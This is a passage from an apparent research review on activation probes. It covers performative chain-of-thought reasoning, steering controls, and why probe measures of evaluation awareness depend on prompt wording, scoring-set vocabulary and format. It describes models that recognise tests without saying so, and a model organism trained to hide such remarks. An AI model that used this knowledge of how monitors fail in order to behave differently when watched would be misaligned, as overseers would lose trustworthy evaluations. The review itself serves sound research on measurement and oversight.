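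The researchers call reasoning performative when the model keeps writing as if it were still working out an answer that the probe can already read with high confidence. In one example, the model had to choose the meaning of the term "New World Order" from four options. The probe gave one option a probability above 90% before the reasoning began, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

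Another of their examples shows that a probe can be highly confident before the model has decided. The question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe first predicted option B, which fits Python 2, with confidence that rose to 90%. The difference between the versions came up at step 38 of the trace, and the trace's answer and the probe's prediction both changed to another option.

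In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher from start to finish. Steps that reconsidered or corrected something were less than half as common in these traces as in the others, which suggests that such steps usually reflect real uncertainty. But the researchers could identify these traces only by looking at each one in full, because traces where confidence stays high look the same at the start as traces where it later changes.

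A probe can be right often enough to save computation without detecting a moment of decision. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence and used the probe's answer, they saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original accuracy.

### Answers readable before the trace

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, predicted models' answers from their activations before the models had written anything. They gave five instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they collected activations at the final colon. Using 500 training questions per task, they subtracted the average activation for questions the model went on to answer "no" from the average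 for those it answered "yes". They then scored new questions by how closely their activations aligned with the resulting direction, w. They report the AUC, the probability that a random "yes" question scores higher than a random "no" question. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Task | AUC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993–0.998 |
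| Judging sports sentences | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 |

The answer was hardest to read from the activations on logical deduction, where reasoning also made most of the models more accurate. This fits the idea that the models compute those answers while writing.

The interventions by Cox and colleagues suggest that a model can have an answer available and still change it when the reasoning points the other way, which is weaker than the pre-commitment they describe. When they replaced the trace with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they inserted a trace edited to imply the opposite answer, the models switched in 52–78% of cases on the anachronism task, where the probe was nearly perfect.

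Cox and colleagues think the probe picks up general concepts from which the answer follows, such as whether a sentence is implausible, so it may not be detecting an answer in the strict sense. A sentence that puts an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima could activate such a concept before the model has done anything like deciding.

### The final answer or the next name

A probe can also succeed by reading the name a model is about to write, whether or not the model has decided on an answer. Suppose a model is working out who has a key and writes "It could be Ben, but Ben left early. So Anna has it." Just before the first "Ben", the activations must contain what the model needs to write that name, so a probe there might read "Ben". A probe just before "Anna" might read "Anna" for the same reason, but this would look like knowledge of the final answer.

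Han and colleagues separated the two by training the same kind of probe on two targets at the same position: the next name the model mentions (M) and its final answer (F). They mainly used a synthetic task, DecisionDepth, in which no surface feature distinguishes the right candidate from the others. They probed the token just before the first mention of a wrong candidate and used only traces in which the right one had not yet appeared, so M and F always differed.

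The two targets have different chance levels. With K candidates, guessing F succeeds 1/K of the time. M is never the right answer, so a probe that had learned only to exclude the right answer would succeed 1/(K − 1) of the time. The emission gap subtracts these levels, averaged over the questions:

Δ = [accuracy on M − mean of 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy on F − mean of 1/K]

For Qwen3.5-4B, this gives (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186), or about 0.70. The probe almost always identified the name about to appear but barely detected the final answer.

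| Model and task | Next name (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) |

The last row is weaker evidence because too few traces met the strict condition and some of its positions come after the right answer has appeared.

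The same team then probed for the final answer throughout Qwen3.5-4B's traces. The probe scored 18% sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, 39% four tokens before, and 86% one token before, then fell back to 39% two tokens after. A researcher who measured only one token before the answer would report that it was highly readable, when the model was just about to write it.

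A low score on F might mean that the probe was too weak to find the signal. To check, Han and colleagues added the correct candidate's activation pattern to the data at three strengths and retrained the probe each time. The probe found the answer 97.5% of the time at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth and 24.9% at about a thirtieth. Without the added pattern, it scored 22.1%, so any natural signal of this form must be very weak. The model could still represent its answer in some other form, which this control would miss.

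The results cover only traces that name a wrong candidate first and end in the correct answer. The researchers also switched off the models' thinking mode, so the reasoning was ordinary text that the prompt requested.

### The opposite order in Qwen3-8B

Han and colleagues then tested Qwen3-8B with thinking switched on, using MMLU questions and the kind of attention probe from *Reasoning Theater*. Here the final answer was much easier to read than the next option mentioned. Over 467 questions, the probe beat its baseline by 63 percentage points for the final answer and 23 for the next option.

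The probe already beat the baseline for the final answer by 40 points before the trace had referred to any option by letter, so it was not just reading recent text. It also tracked the model's answer and not simply the most plausible option. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's wrong letter 80% of the time and the correct letter 12%.

The confound therefore doesn't account for the early answers in *Reasoning Theater*, at least on this kind of question. Comparing the sizes requires some care, because the next option keeps changing during a trace and is therefore harder to predict than the final answer, which stays the same.

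It isn't clear why the order reversed, because the model, task, probe and positions all changed at once. Han and colleagues tried to vary the model and task separately, but the probes for the next name did not train reliably on DecisionDepth with the new method. In an exploratory run, Qwen3.5-4B also showed the final answer more strongly on MMLU in the one layer with reliable results. Since this model had shown the opposite on DecisionDepth, the change of model probably isn't the whole explanation.

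### Readable partial results

Probes can detect intermediate values in a calculation even when they can't detect the answer. At the last token of the prompt, Dalton's probes identified the carry into a column 71–74% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. They identified the digits of the result 23% of the time, slightly below the 25% for always guessing the most common digit.

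The probes' failure doesn't show that the models couldn't answer at that point. On a separate set of 100 shorter problems, the same two models gave the correct sum 98–99% of the time without reasoning. A model writes its answer one token at a time, so it doesn't need to represent every digit at the end of the prompt. Dalton also trained each probe on fewer than 200 problems, which is not many for telling ten digits apart.

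The models' later answers also differed from the one available at the start. When Dalton supplied the first two thirds of a model's own trace and asked for the answer, accuracy fell to 17–19%, perhaps because the models continued with partial sums. For 10 of the 100 problems, the less trained model could solve the problem directly but had written a complete trace that ended in a wrong answer. Given that trace, it repeated the wrong answer every time.

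*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) uses interventions to test whether a model's output depends on an intermediate value. It reports positions where a probe can read such a value but the output doesn't depend on it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes work by Mehrafarin and colleagues, who copied activations from a trace into another run of the model. The copied activations could produce the correct answer even when the trace had ended in a wrong one.

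### A control for a "reasoning feature"

Some studies look for a sign that the model is reasoning at all, rather than for a particular answer. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked for features that were more active when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning than when it asked for a direct answer.

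Such a feature might only track the style of reasoning. As a pseudo-reasoning control, He et al. told the model to restate the problem using words such as "First" and "Next", do no calculations, and then give the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, this prompt activated the feature less than a direct question did, while several differently worded requests to think or explain activated it strongly.

The control makes it unlikely that the feature tracks one phrase or a tendency toward long answers. It is less informative about whether the feature tracks formatted text. The main analysis measures the feature at the first token of the reply, before the model has written any formatted text, so the difference could come from the instruction not to calculate.

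Activating the feature at that first token raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 24.5% to 73.3%, even though the prompt didn't ask it to reason. Its replies also grew from an average of 17 tokens to 83, so the feature may work mainly by making the model write out its steps. Suppressing 25 such features in Qwen3-4B lowered its accuracy with reasoning from 61% to 12%, while the replies stayed about as long, so shorter replies don't explain the drop.

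### What steering adds

To test whether a probe's direction affects the answer, researchers change the activations along it, which they call steering. Cox and colleagues added a multiple of their direction at every token after the prompt:

x′ₜ = xₜ + αw

They started from questions that the model had answered correctly and steered it towards the opposite answer. A large change in any direction can disrupt a model, so they also steered with random vectors of equal length, perpendicular to w. These flipped the answer up to about half the time, as expected if the model were guessing. The probe direction flipped it more often in every combination of model and task.

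In some of the flipped cases, the trace contained a made-up premise that supported the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. Cox and colleagues take these coherent failures as evidence that steering changed a belief and did not simply break the reasoning. This is less convincing given their own check, in which the judge found that 108 of 200 randomly sampled flipped answers combined false premises with a conclusion that didn't follow.

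The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have pushed the model directly towards "yes" or "no". That could flip the answer even if the model had not committed to one earlier. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer begins.

Their steering method had almost no effect on gpt-oss-20b, the one reasoning model they tested. The probe still reached an AUC above 0.9 on anachronisms, but steering did not flip the answers more often than the random directions did. The evidence for causal commitment therefore comes from older models not trained to reason at length.

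Dalton found a similar mismatch. For an activation h with carry c, Dalton moved its position along the probe's direction u to the average for the opposite carry:

h′ = h + (μ₁₋c − h·u)u

If the model used this direction to store the carry, Dalton's edit should have changed the matching digit of the answer. But the edit's effect on the model's preference for the altered answer was not detectably different from that of edits along random directions. Dalton edited only one token in one layer at a time, so the model may also store the carry elsewhere.

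A failed intervention needs a control showing that the method can change the answer. Han and colleagues first tested their steering at the position where the model writes its answer. It changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from the method. In a separate exploratory test, they replaced the entire activation before one name with the activation from before another. The next name changed as intended in 70% of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without any swap. This would be expected if the activation carried the next word and not the conclusion, though the team had not set a threshold for the test in advance.

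### When an intervention changes the mechanism

Even an intervention that works may not show what the model does without it. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b as it added three-digit numbers step by step. They changed a number in the trace, for example turning 511 + 30 into 611 + 30, and checked whether the model then wrote 641. Averaged over the steps, the model followed the change 39% of the time.

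This could mean that the model often doesn't use the written numbers. Kang and colleagues suspected instead that it normally uses them but relies on them less when they look wrong. They tested this on one step by controlling the model's attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences the current one.

| Attention pattern during the changed step | Followed the changed number |
|---|---|
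| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Fixed to patterns from other changed problems | 14.7% |
| Fixed to patterns from unchanged problems | 73.3% |

Fixing the model's attention patterns was not enough to make it follow the change, since patterns from other changed problems had no such effect. The model's attention apparently shifts when a number doesn't fit. If so, an ordinary edit would underestimate how much the model relies on that step in an unedited trace.

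Napa and colleagues found that models can rarely report changes to their traces when asked, but a model may still adjust to a change internally. The errors in Kang and colleagues' study were easy to notice. When the model could continue writing, it explicitly corrected the error in 44 of the 60 traces that the researchers read.

The 73% can't be taken as the true figure, because fixing the attention is also an unnatural intervention. It stops the model from checking the number against the rest of the trace, which may be part of how it normally adds. The effect was weaker at most other steps, and the task was simple addition.

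The same objection applies to steering, whether or not it changes the answer. A model may compensate for a change to a direction it normally uses, making the direction appear irrelevant. An intervention can also activate a normally dormant pathway, as Kang and colleagues note, citing Makelov and colleagues. A successful flip therefore shows that a direction can affect the answer, but we need further evidence to show that it does so in ordinary use.

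### Moving a probe to other text

A probe trained on one kind of text may fail on another. *Reasoning Theater* trained its probes on MMLU-Redux and applied them unchanged to GPQA Diamond. For DeepSeek-R1, average accuracy was 88% on MMLU-Redux and 68% on GPQA Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, average accuracy on GPQA Diamond was 51%, and the probe also became more overconfident.

This complicates the comparison of easy and hard questions, because a lower score on GPQA Diamond could mean that the model decides later or that the probe transfers poorly to those questions. Training the probe further on 19 GPQA questions barely changed its accuracy, but 19 may be too few to help. Forced answers support the comparison better, because they involve no trained probe and showed the same difference between the benchmarks.

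It could also matter whether the training text is on-policy, meaning written by the model being studied. These researchers used on-policy traces. Feeding a saved trace back into the same model seems harmless. When Han and colleagues did this, the emission gap was 0.694, almost the same as before. Training on another author's text is riskier because the probe could learn to recognise that author's style, or the model's response to words it would not have generated, and then fail on the model's own traces.

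Both benchmarks consist of single questions with four options, so good transfer between them would be weak evidence that the probe works in a long conversation with tools and earlier messages. A developer who wants to monitor such conversations needs to test the probe on real ones the model has had. The test needs to measure calibration as well as accuracy, because a developer who acts on a 95% confidence reading needs such readings to be right about 95% of the time.

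## Can the wording of the contrasting prompts reverse what an activation probe shows?

Some activation probes use a direction obtained from two sets of prompts that the researcher writes to differ in one property. The wording of those prompts therefore affects what the probe measures.

Evaluation awareness is the best-studied case. Two research teams used activation probes to study whether larger models distinguish tests from ordinary use more sharply, and found conflicting trends. A later experiment produced both rising and falling trends from the same four models by changing only the wording of the contrasting prompts. So wording can reverse the result, though it probably doesn't explain why the two teams disagreed.

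### From two sets of prompts to one score

Researchers turned to activations because the alternatives have faults. Asking a model whether a conversation is a test suggests that it might be one. Counting remarks about testing in the model's traces misses tests that it recognises without comment. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI found signs of this in Claude. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it spontaneously mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

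The method that later studies copied comes from Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They worked with Llama-3.3-70B. In one of their contrasting pairs, both prompts ask the model whether it is aware of undergoing an evaluation, with the options "Yes" and "No". The prompts differ only in the answer letter that the researchers prefilled. Other studies put a sentence about testing or ordinary use in front of a task. In either case, the direction d is the usual difference of average activations at a given layer, test-like minus ordinary use, scaled to length 1. To score a new prompt x with T tokens, the researcher projects each token's activation hₜ onto d and takes the average:

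s(x) = (1/T) · Σₜ hₜ · d

A good direction gives tests higher scores than ordinary requests. AUROC measures how reliably it does so. This is the AUC that Cox and colleagues used, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. An AUROC of 0.2 separates the two groups as well as 0.8 does, but with the order reversed. Studies of model size therefore often use the distance from chance at the best layer:

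score = max over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|

Probes are usually scored on a 400-prompt subset of the Situational Awareness Dataset, half labelled as testing and half as deployment. On this set, the probe that Nguyen and colleagues chose for their later experiments had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions at the same layer, 0.584 for prompt length alone, and 0.598 for a count of special characters. They concluded that the probe had found a meaningful feature rather than a spurious correlation.

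### Two results on model size

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The score rose with model size, and they described the rise as a power law that could help forecast the behaviour of future models. They left Qwen models out of the main analysis. Qwen scores did not rise with size, and earlier work had reported that Qwen's training data included some benchmarks.

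Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models, including Qwen models and more sizes per family. In Gemma 2, AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion to 0.792 at 3 billion, then fell to 0.690 at 7 billion, and was 0.730 at 32 billion. Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the scoring set. The models could not complete its questions from the first 60% of the text, and they predicted those questions less accurately than similar ones.

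One reading is that the families really differ. Another is that the score depends on choices that neither study varied.

### Thirty-six framings of the same tasks

Noël tested the second possibility in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*. He wrote six framings that announce a test and six that describe ordinary use, then paired each test framing with each ordinary one. The task text was byte-for-byte identical in all 36 pairs. For each of four Qwen 2.5 models, he built one direction from each pair and scored all the directions on the same 400 prompts.

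In three of the pairs, the test framing describes "a supervised trial environment" in which human supervisors are watching the session. Only the ordinary-use framing differs:

| Ordinary-use framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A production service answering an app's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
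| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

The correlation is with the logarithm of the parameter count. Each of these framings reasonably describes ordinary use, but a researcher who chose the first would report that evaluation awareness grows with model size, while one who chose the third would report that it shrinks. Across all 36 pairs, the correlations ranged from −0.988 to +0.939; 21 were positive and 15 were negative.

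A correlation over four points is unreliable, so the signs could be noise. If every slope were random and symmetric around zero, there would be an 83% chance that all six test framings would each have both positive and negative slopes among their six pairs. To check, Noël split the scoring prompts into random halves and computed each pair's slope on each half. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after a standard correction for halving the number of prompts. So a given wording produces much the same slope whichever prompts the researcher scores.

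This shows that each wording's slope is stable across prompts, but not that it is stable across models. All the slopes come from the same four models, and a different set of model sizes might give each wording a different slope. The experiment does show that the wording determines the apparent trend among these four models.

The slopes also ranged from negative to positive in two other families, from −0.622 to +0.999 across six sizes of Qwen3 and from −0.843 to +0.995 across four sizes of OLMo-2. Most slopes were positive in all three families (58%, 67% and 83%), which suggests a rising trend, but 17% to 42% of the wordings, depending on the family, would have shown the opposite.

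### What the subtraction leaves behind

When both sides of a contrast contain the same tasks, the tasks largely cancel out, leaving all the differences between the two framings, including many unrelated to testing. In the first row of the table, one side mentions supervisors and flagged sessions, while the other mentions an unfinished job and a waiting user. A direction built from that pair may partly reflect whether the prompt is about an agent.

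Noël compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two directions built from the same framing pair on different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while two built from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Adding more tasks therefore makes the direction very precise but doesn't bring it closer to the one that another wording would give.

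About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all 36 pairs. This common part could be a general representation of testing, or it could reflect something else that all the test framings share, such as their formal tone.

### How much of the score belongs to the model?

Noël used generalizability theory to quantify the problem. Cronbach and colleagues set out the theory in 1972 for measurements that depend on how someone chooses to measure. In this theory, the thing under study, here the model, is the object of measurement, and a facet is any kind of choice that could reasonably have been made differently, such as the framing or the sample of prompts. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' replies, describes the two stages of the analysis. A G-study estimates how much each facet and combination of facets contributes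 to the variance in scores. A D-study then uses those estimates to predict how dependable an average over more prompts, models or runs would be.

For the four Qwen 2.5 models, consistent differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the score. The interaction between model and framing accounted for much more, meaning that the order of the models changed with the wording. In the table above, the 7B model scores highest with the agent framing, the 3B model with the production service and the 0.5B model with the private chat. Over all 36 pairs, the smallest model came first 11 times and the largest 14 times.

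The exact share shouldn't be generalised, because it depends on how varied the framings are and how different the models are. One researcher wrote all the framings, and these four models belong to a single family. The share was 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2.

Unstated details of the pipeline mattered even more than the framing. Noël wrote 12 versions of the software, each consistent with the published descriptions. They differed in which layers could supply the maximum, whether the average included whitespace tokens, whether the program cut off long prompts, and which line endings the prompt file used. When the analysis included software version as another facet, it accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. At one point, a change in line endings alone reversed the sign of a main result. Chaudhary and colleagues had noticed a similar sensitivity when they tried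 three chat templates on gpt-oss-20b. The default template produced a substantially higher score than the other two.

### How many framings does a comparison need?

The D-study gives a formula for the reliability of a comparison between models when a researcher averages over k framings and n blocks of scoring items:

Eρ²(k, n) = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘf/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣ/(kn))

Eρ² lies between 0 and 1, and researchers conventionally ask for at least 0.80. Its terms are:

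- σ²ₘ is the variance between models that remains after averaging over every framing and item, so it is the part a comparison is supposed to detect.
- σ²ₘf is the variance from the interaction of model and framing. It measures how much the gaps between models change with the wording, and averaging over k framings divides it by k.
- σ²ₘᵢ is the same for model and items. Scoring more blocks of items reduces it.
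- σ²ᵣ is what remains, including random error, and both kinds of averaging reduce it.

The effect of framing by itself does not appear, because a framing that raises every model's score equally leaves the comparison between models unchanged. Such a shift does matter when reporting the level of a single model's score. For that purpose, the theory has a stricter coefficient, Φ, which counts the shift as error.

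Suppose the variance between models is 1, the variance from model and framing is 2.25, and the other two terms are small enough to ignore. With one framing, the reliability is 1 / (1 + 2.25), or about 0.31. With nine framings, it is 1 / (1 + 2.25/9) = 1 / 1.25 = 0.80. Scoring a thousand times as many items with one framing would leave the reliability at 0.31, because the items weren't the source of the error.

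The actual reliability for Qwen 2.5 was much lower, at 0.018 with one framing and one block of items. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021 and unlimited framings only to 0.541, so reaching 0.80 would take more of both. Noël says a comparison needs nine framings, but this assumes that models differ as much as the published scores suggest. Those scores varied by 0.102 across the four models, while the averages over all framings varied by only 0.023. For OLMo-2, where he could estimate the real differences between models, the formula gave ten framings.

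These numbers are also calculated as if the framings were independent draws, but the 36 pairs reuse six texts on each side, so they vary much less than 36 unrelated pairs would. Accounting for this reuse lowers the estimated reliability of the full design from 0.629 to 0.257. By the stricter calculation, a sound comparison would need 56 different test framings.

Nine, ten and 56 are too uncertain to serve as standards, because variance estimates from four models are very imprecise. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which applied the same theory to five models, estimated a reliability of 0.251 with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The more dependable conclusion is that a single framing is too few and that extra scoring items can't make up for it.

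### A scoring set that vocabulary can separate

The scoring set has a fault that varying the framing would not fix. Its test prompts are mostly synthetic multiple-choice questions, while its ordinary prompts are real requests, such as one for a lecture on project planning. Noël trained a simple classifier that used only which of 725 words each prompt contained. It separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.993 on prompts left out of its training, compared with 0.515 when the labels were shuffled. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated a test, and words such as "write" and "message" indicated ordinary use.

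Unlike the activation probes, the word classifier was trained on the scoring set's labels, so the comparison between them is not fair. But the result still means that any direction that responds to multiple-choice format, or to the source of the text, will appear to detect tests.

The baselines that Nguyen and colleagues used could not reveal this. They covered only two of many surface features, prompt length and special characters, and tested random directions at one fixed layer. The score in the size studies, however, is the best result across dozens of layers, ignoring sign, so even a meaningless direction has many chances to do well. Noël therefore ran a control task under the same rules, building each direction from contrasting pairs with randomly flipped signs. On the four Qwen 2.5 models that both he and Manek studied, these directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published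 scores. Manek's released code has two prompt layouts, and no model clearly beat the control under both. For the 7B model, the published score of 0.190 was below the control's average under either layout (0.220 and 0.203).

Directions for refusal, the tendency to decline harmful requests, are built in the same way as those for evaluation awareness and have the same problem. When Noël included them, only 3 of 11 combinations of model and concept exceeded the control by two standard deviations. Words alone separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.993, the same as for separating tests from ordinary use.

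### What is left of the trend with size

Of the two published results, the rising trend is better supported. Noël estimated how much choosing the best layer raises Chaudhary and colleagues' scores and subtracted that amount. The correlation with model size fell only slightly, from +0.600 to +0.561. He could not run the random-sign control on those 15 models, which have up to 70 billion parameters. Nobody has varied the wording on them either, so the trend has been shown for only one set of contrasting prompts.

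Manek's main claim was that in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the best-scoring layer was near the end of the network in small models and much earlier in the largest ones. But neighbouring layers score so similarly that the location of the peak is unstable. When Noël resampled the items, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the network, and in one case across 83%. The shift with model size may be real, but this method can't locate the peak precisely enough to show it.

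Both studies appear to have used the same contrasting prompts, a set of 203 pairs from Nguyen and colleagues. Noël therefore isn't justified in attributing their disagreement to wording just because both correlations fall within the range of his 36 pairs. The studies used different models, including different generations of Gemma and Llama, and software written separately for each. Noël also found that two released score files seem to have their layers and items swapped, and that the sign of one published trend depends on which order is correct. Any of these is a better explanation than wording. The framing experiment shows that generalising from one set of prompts was unjustified in both studies, but it doesn't explain why they disagree.

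When asked directly, larger models are modestly better at identifying tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), 37 open models judged whether conversations came from tests. AUROC rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size, and instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, added 0.05 to 0.17. These results can't confirm the trend in the probes, because the ability to identify tests when asked had almost no correlation across models with the strength of the probe signal (−0.11).

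### When a probe mistakes format for testing

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, approached the problem from the training data. Many probes learn from benchmark questions on one side and chat messages on the other. These differ in context, meaning whether someone is testing the model or using it, but they also differ in format. Devbunova separated the two with a design that contains every combination:

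| | Test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from standard benchmarks | User requests that another model rewrote as benchmark questions |
| Free-form text | Opening lines from a dialogue test | User requests as people wrote them |

The first probe trained only on the usual contrast, benchmark questions against unchanged user requests, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B. A second probe trained on all four groups, so format no longer predicted the label. The table shows how often each probe classified prompts as tests:

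| Prompts | Usual training | All four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Free-form test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

After the usual training, the probe was detecting format, so it mislabeled nearly all ordinary requests in benchmark format as tests and missed every test in free-form text.

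Devbunova ruled out some simpler explanations. She matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and user requests before training. When she rewrote requests in an academic tone but without the benchmark format, almost none were classified as tests, so formal language was not the cause. Some of the rewritten requests accidentally included an answer at first. Removing those answers raised the error rate from 55–70% to 94–95%, so the earlier rate had understated the problem.

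Devbunova takes the second probe's success as a sign that it learned the context once format stopped being useful, but the probe could instead have learned to recognise the dialogue collection, or the style of the model that rewrote the requests. The prompts labelled as tests come from different collections than the user requests, and Devbunova evaluated the probe on prompts from the collections used to train it. Training the probe on some sources and testing it on others would be a stricter check.

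Nayan and colleagues used Devbunova's prompts to question 32 models directly. The best AUROC was 0.622, and several models that had done well on ordinary transcripts fell to about chance. Gemma 2 9B, for example, dropped from 0.676 to 0.508 because it classified benchmark-style prompts as tests regardless of their purpose. The confusion between format and testing therefore also affects models' direct answers.

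They also report that an activation probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 when they reworded the prompts of the Situational Awareness Dataset, even where the models' answers collapsed. They take this as evidence that the activations represent testing independently of format. But vocabulary alone can almost perfectly separate the prompts in this dataset. A rewording that preserves a prompt's meaning also preserves its topic, and the probe could rely on the topic.

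These results do not show that models lack evaluation awareness. Devbunova says she makes no such claim, and Noël limits his conclusion to the method of measurement. The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models. Devbunova studied one model with 8 billion parameters. Noël's main results come from four models with at most 7 billion, though he also checked models with up to 32 billion. A frontier model might represent testing so distinctly that the wording hardly matters, but nobody has shown this with the necessary controls.

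### Does the model itself treat the prompt as a test?

So far, the labels have come from the source of each prompt. But a model may classify a benchmark question as a real request, or a real conversation as a possible test. A probe that matches the labels would then be wrong about how the model classified the prompt.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared a probe's scores with what models wrote. They built the probe's directions from 16 pairs of short prompts such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". At the best layer, these directions separated test prompts from real conversations in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7. But for individual prompts, the probe's score hardly predicted whether the model's output showed awareness of a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value,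 about what random directions produced. At least 93.9% of the outputs showed no awareness, which left little for any probe to predict. A model may also recognise a test without saying so, which is the reason for using a probe.

Donnelly and colleagues got around this by training a model to signal when it recognised a test. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on fictional documents about models that add the symbol § to an answer when they believe they are being tested. Further training removed most remarks about testing from its reasoning. They then used the symbol to label each prompt. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to one standard set of exam questions, but in fewer than 1% when the system message said that the conversation was not an evaluation.

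The team then built ten probes from the original model, which had not been trained to write the symbol, and used them to predict when the trained model would write it. Four of the probes simply contrasted test-like prompts with ordinary ones. Their median AUROC across four sets of prompts ranged from 0.45 to 0.56, roughly chance. The other six were trained on reasoning traces, and the best of them reached 0.661.

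One simple contrast, using the same 16 pairs as Heidari's probe, did score 0.931 on a set of reasoning problems. But the problems in that set began with "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. The same direction scored between 0.44 and 0.50 on the other three sets, so testing on the reasoning problems alone would have made it look like an excellent detector.

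Steering the model along the direction towards testing raised the share of answers with the symbol from 5.0% to 40.8% on one set of harmful requests, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.2%. A direction can therefore influence whether a model acts as if it were being tested, yet fail to detect when the model does so unprompted.

The symbol is also a limited label, because it tracked cues such as exam format but not suspicions about a request's purpose, which had sometimes appeared in the original model's output. On tasks with tools, the trained model rarely wrote the symbol even when told it was being evaluated. The poor results therefore concern one kind of recognition in one specially trained model.

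### Choosing the best questions for each model

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, dealt with the effect of wording by looking for the wordings that work best for each model, rather than averaging over many. Their benchmark doesn't read activations, so it also covers closed models. It shows a model a transcript and asks whether the conversation came from an evaluation or from real use. The score is the share of questions the model answers with "evaluation".

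They wrote or adapted 20 such questions. One asks whether the output is more likely to go to a user or to someone who will grade it. For each model, they set aside a fifth of the transcripts and tried all 21,699 combinations of up to five questions on them. They kept the combination with the highest AUROC and checked it on other transcripts. This raised AUROC by up to 0.08 over a fixed set of five questions from earlier work. No question was among the best for all six models in one comparison, and four of the 20 were never chosen.

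Selecting the best wording suits Li and colleagues, who want to know whether a model can recognise tests at all, because a question that fails to bring out the ability only leads them to underestimate it. Averaging over wordings, by contrast, shows how models compare under typical conditions. Selection is safe only if the researcher measures the final score on separate data, because the best of 21,699 combinations will look good partly by luck. Someone who chose the best of Noël's 36 framing pairs for each model would face the same risk, and would need to take the best of 36 tries for the random-sign control too.

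Asking about evaluation may make a model more inclined to answer "evaluation", so Li and colleagues report AUROC rather than accuracy. If the question raises all transcripts' scores equally, their order doesn't change, and neither does AUROC. If it raises the scores of ambiguous real conversations more than those of obvious tests, AUROC changes too, and the benchmark can't detect that.

The transcripts also introduced a bias that better questions would not remove. When six models judged one another's real coding sessions, which model had written the replies explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores. Every judge rated sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like ordinary use. A model could therefore appear better or worse at recognising tests depending on which model's conversations were used as examples of real use. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the final messages in each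 session with new ones from the judging model, but the difference persisted. They recommend taking the real conversations from the tested model's own family.

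## How do chat templates, reply openings and answer requests change the measured effect of reasoning?

Prompt wording also affects a simpler measurement: how much more accurate a model becomes when it reasons before answering. This gain is a difference between two conditions:

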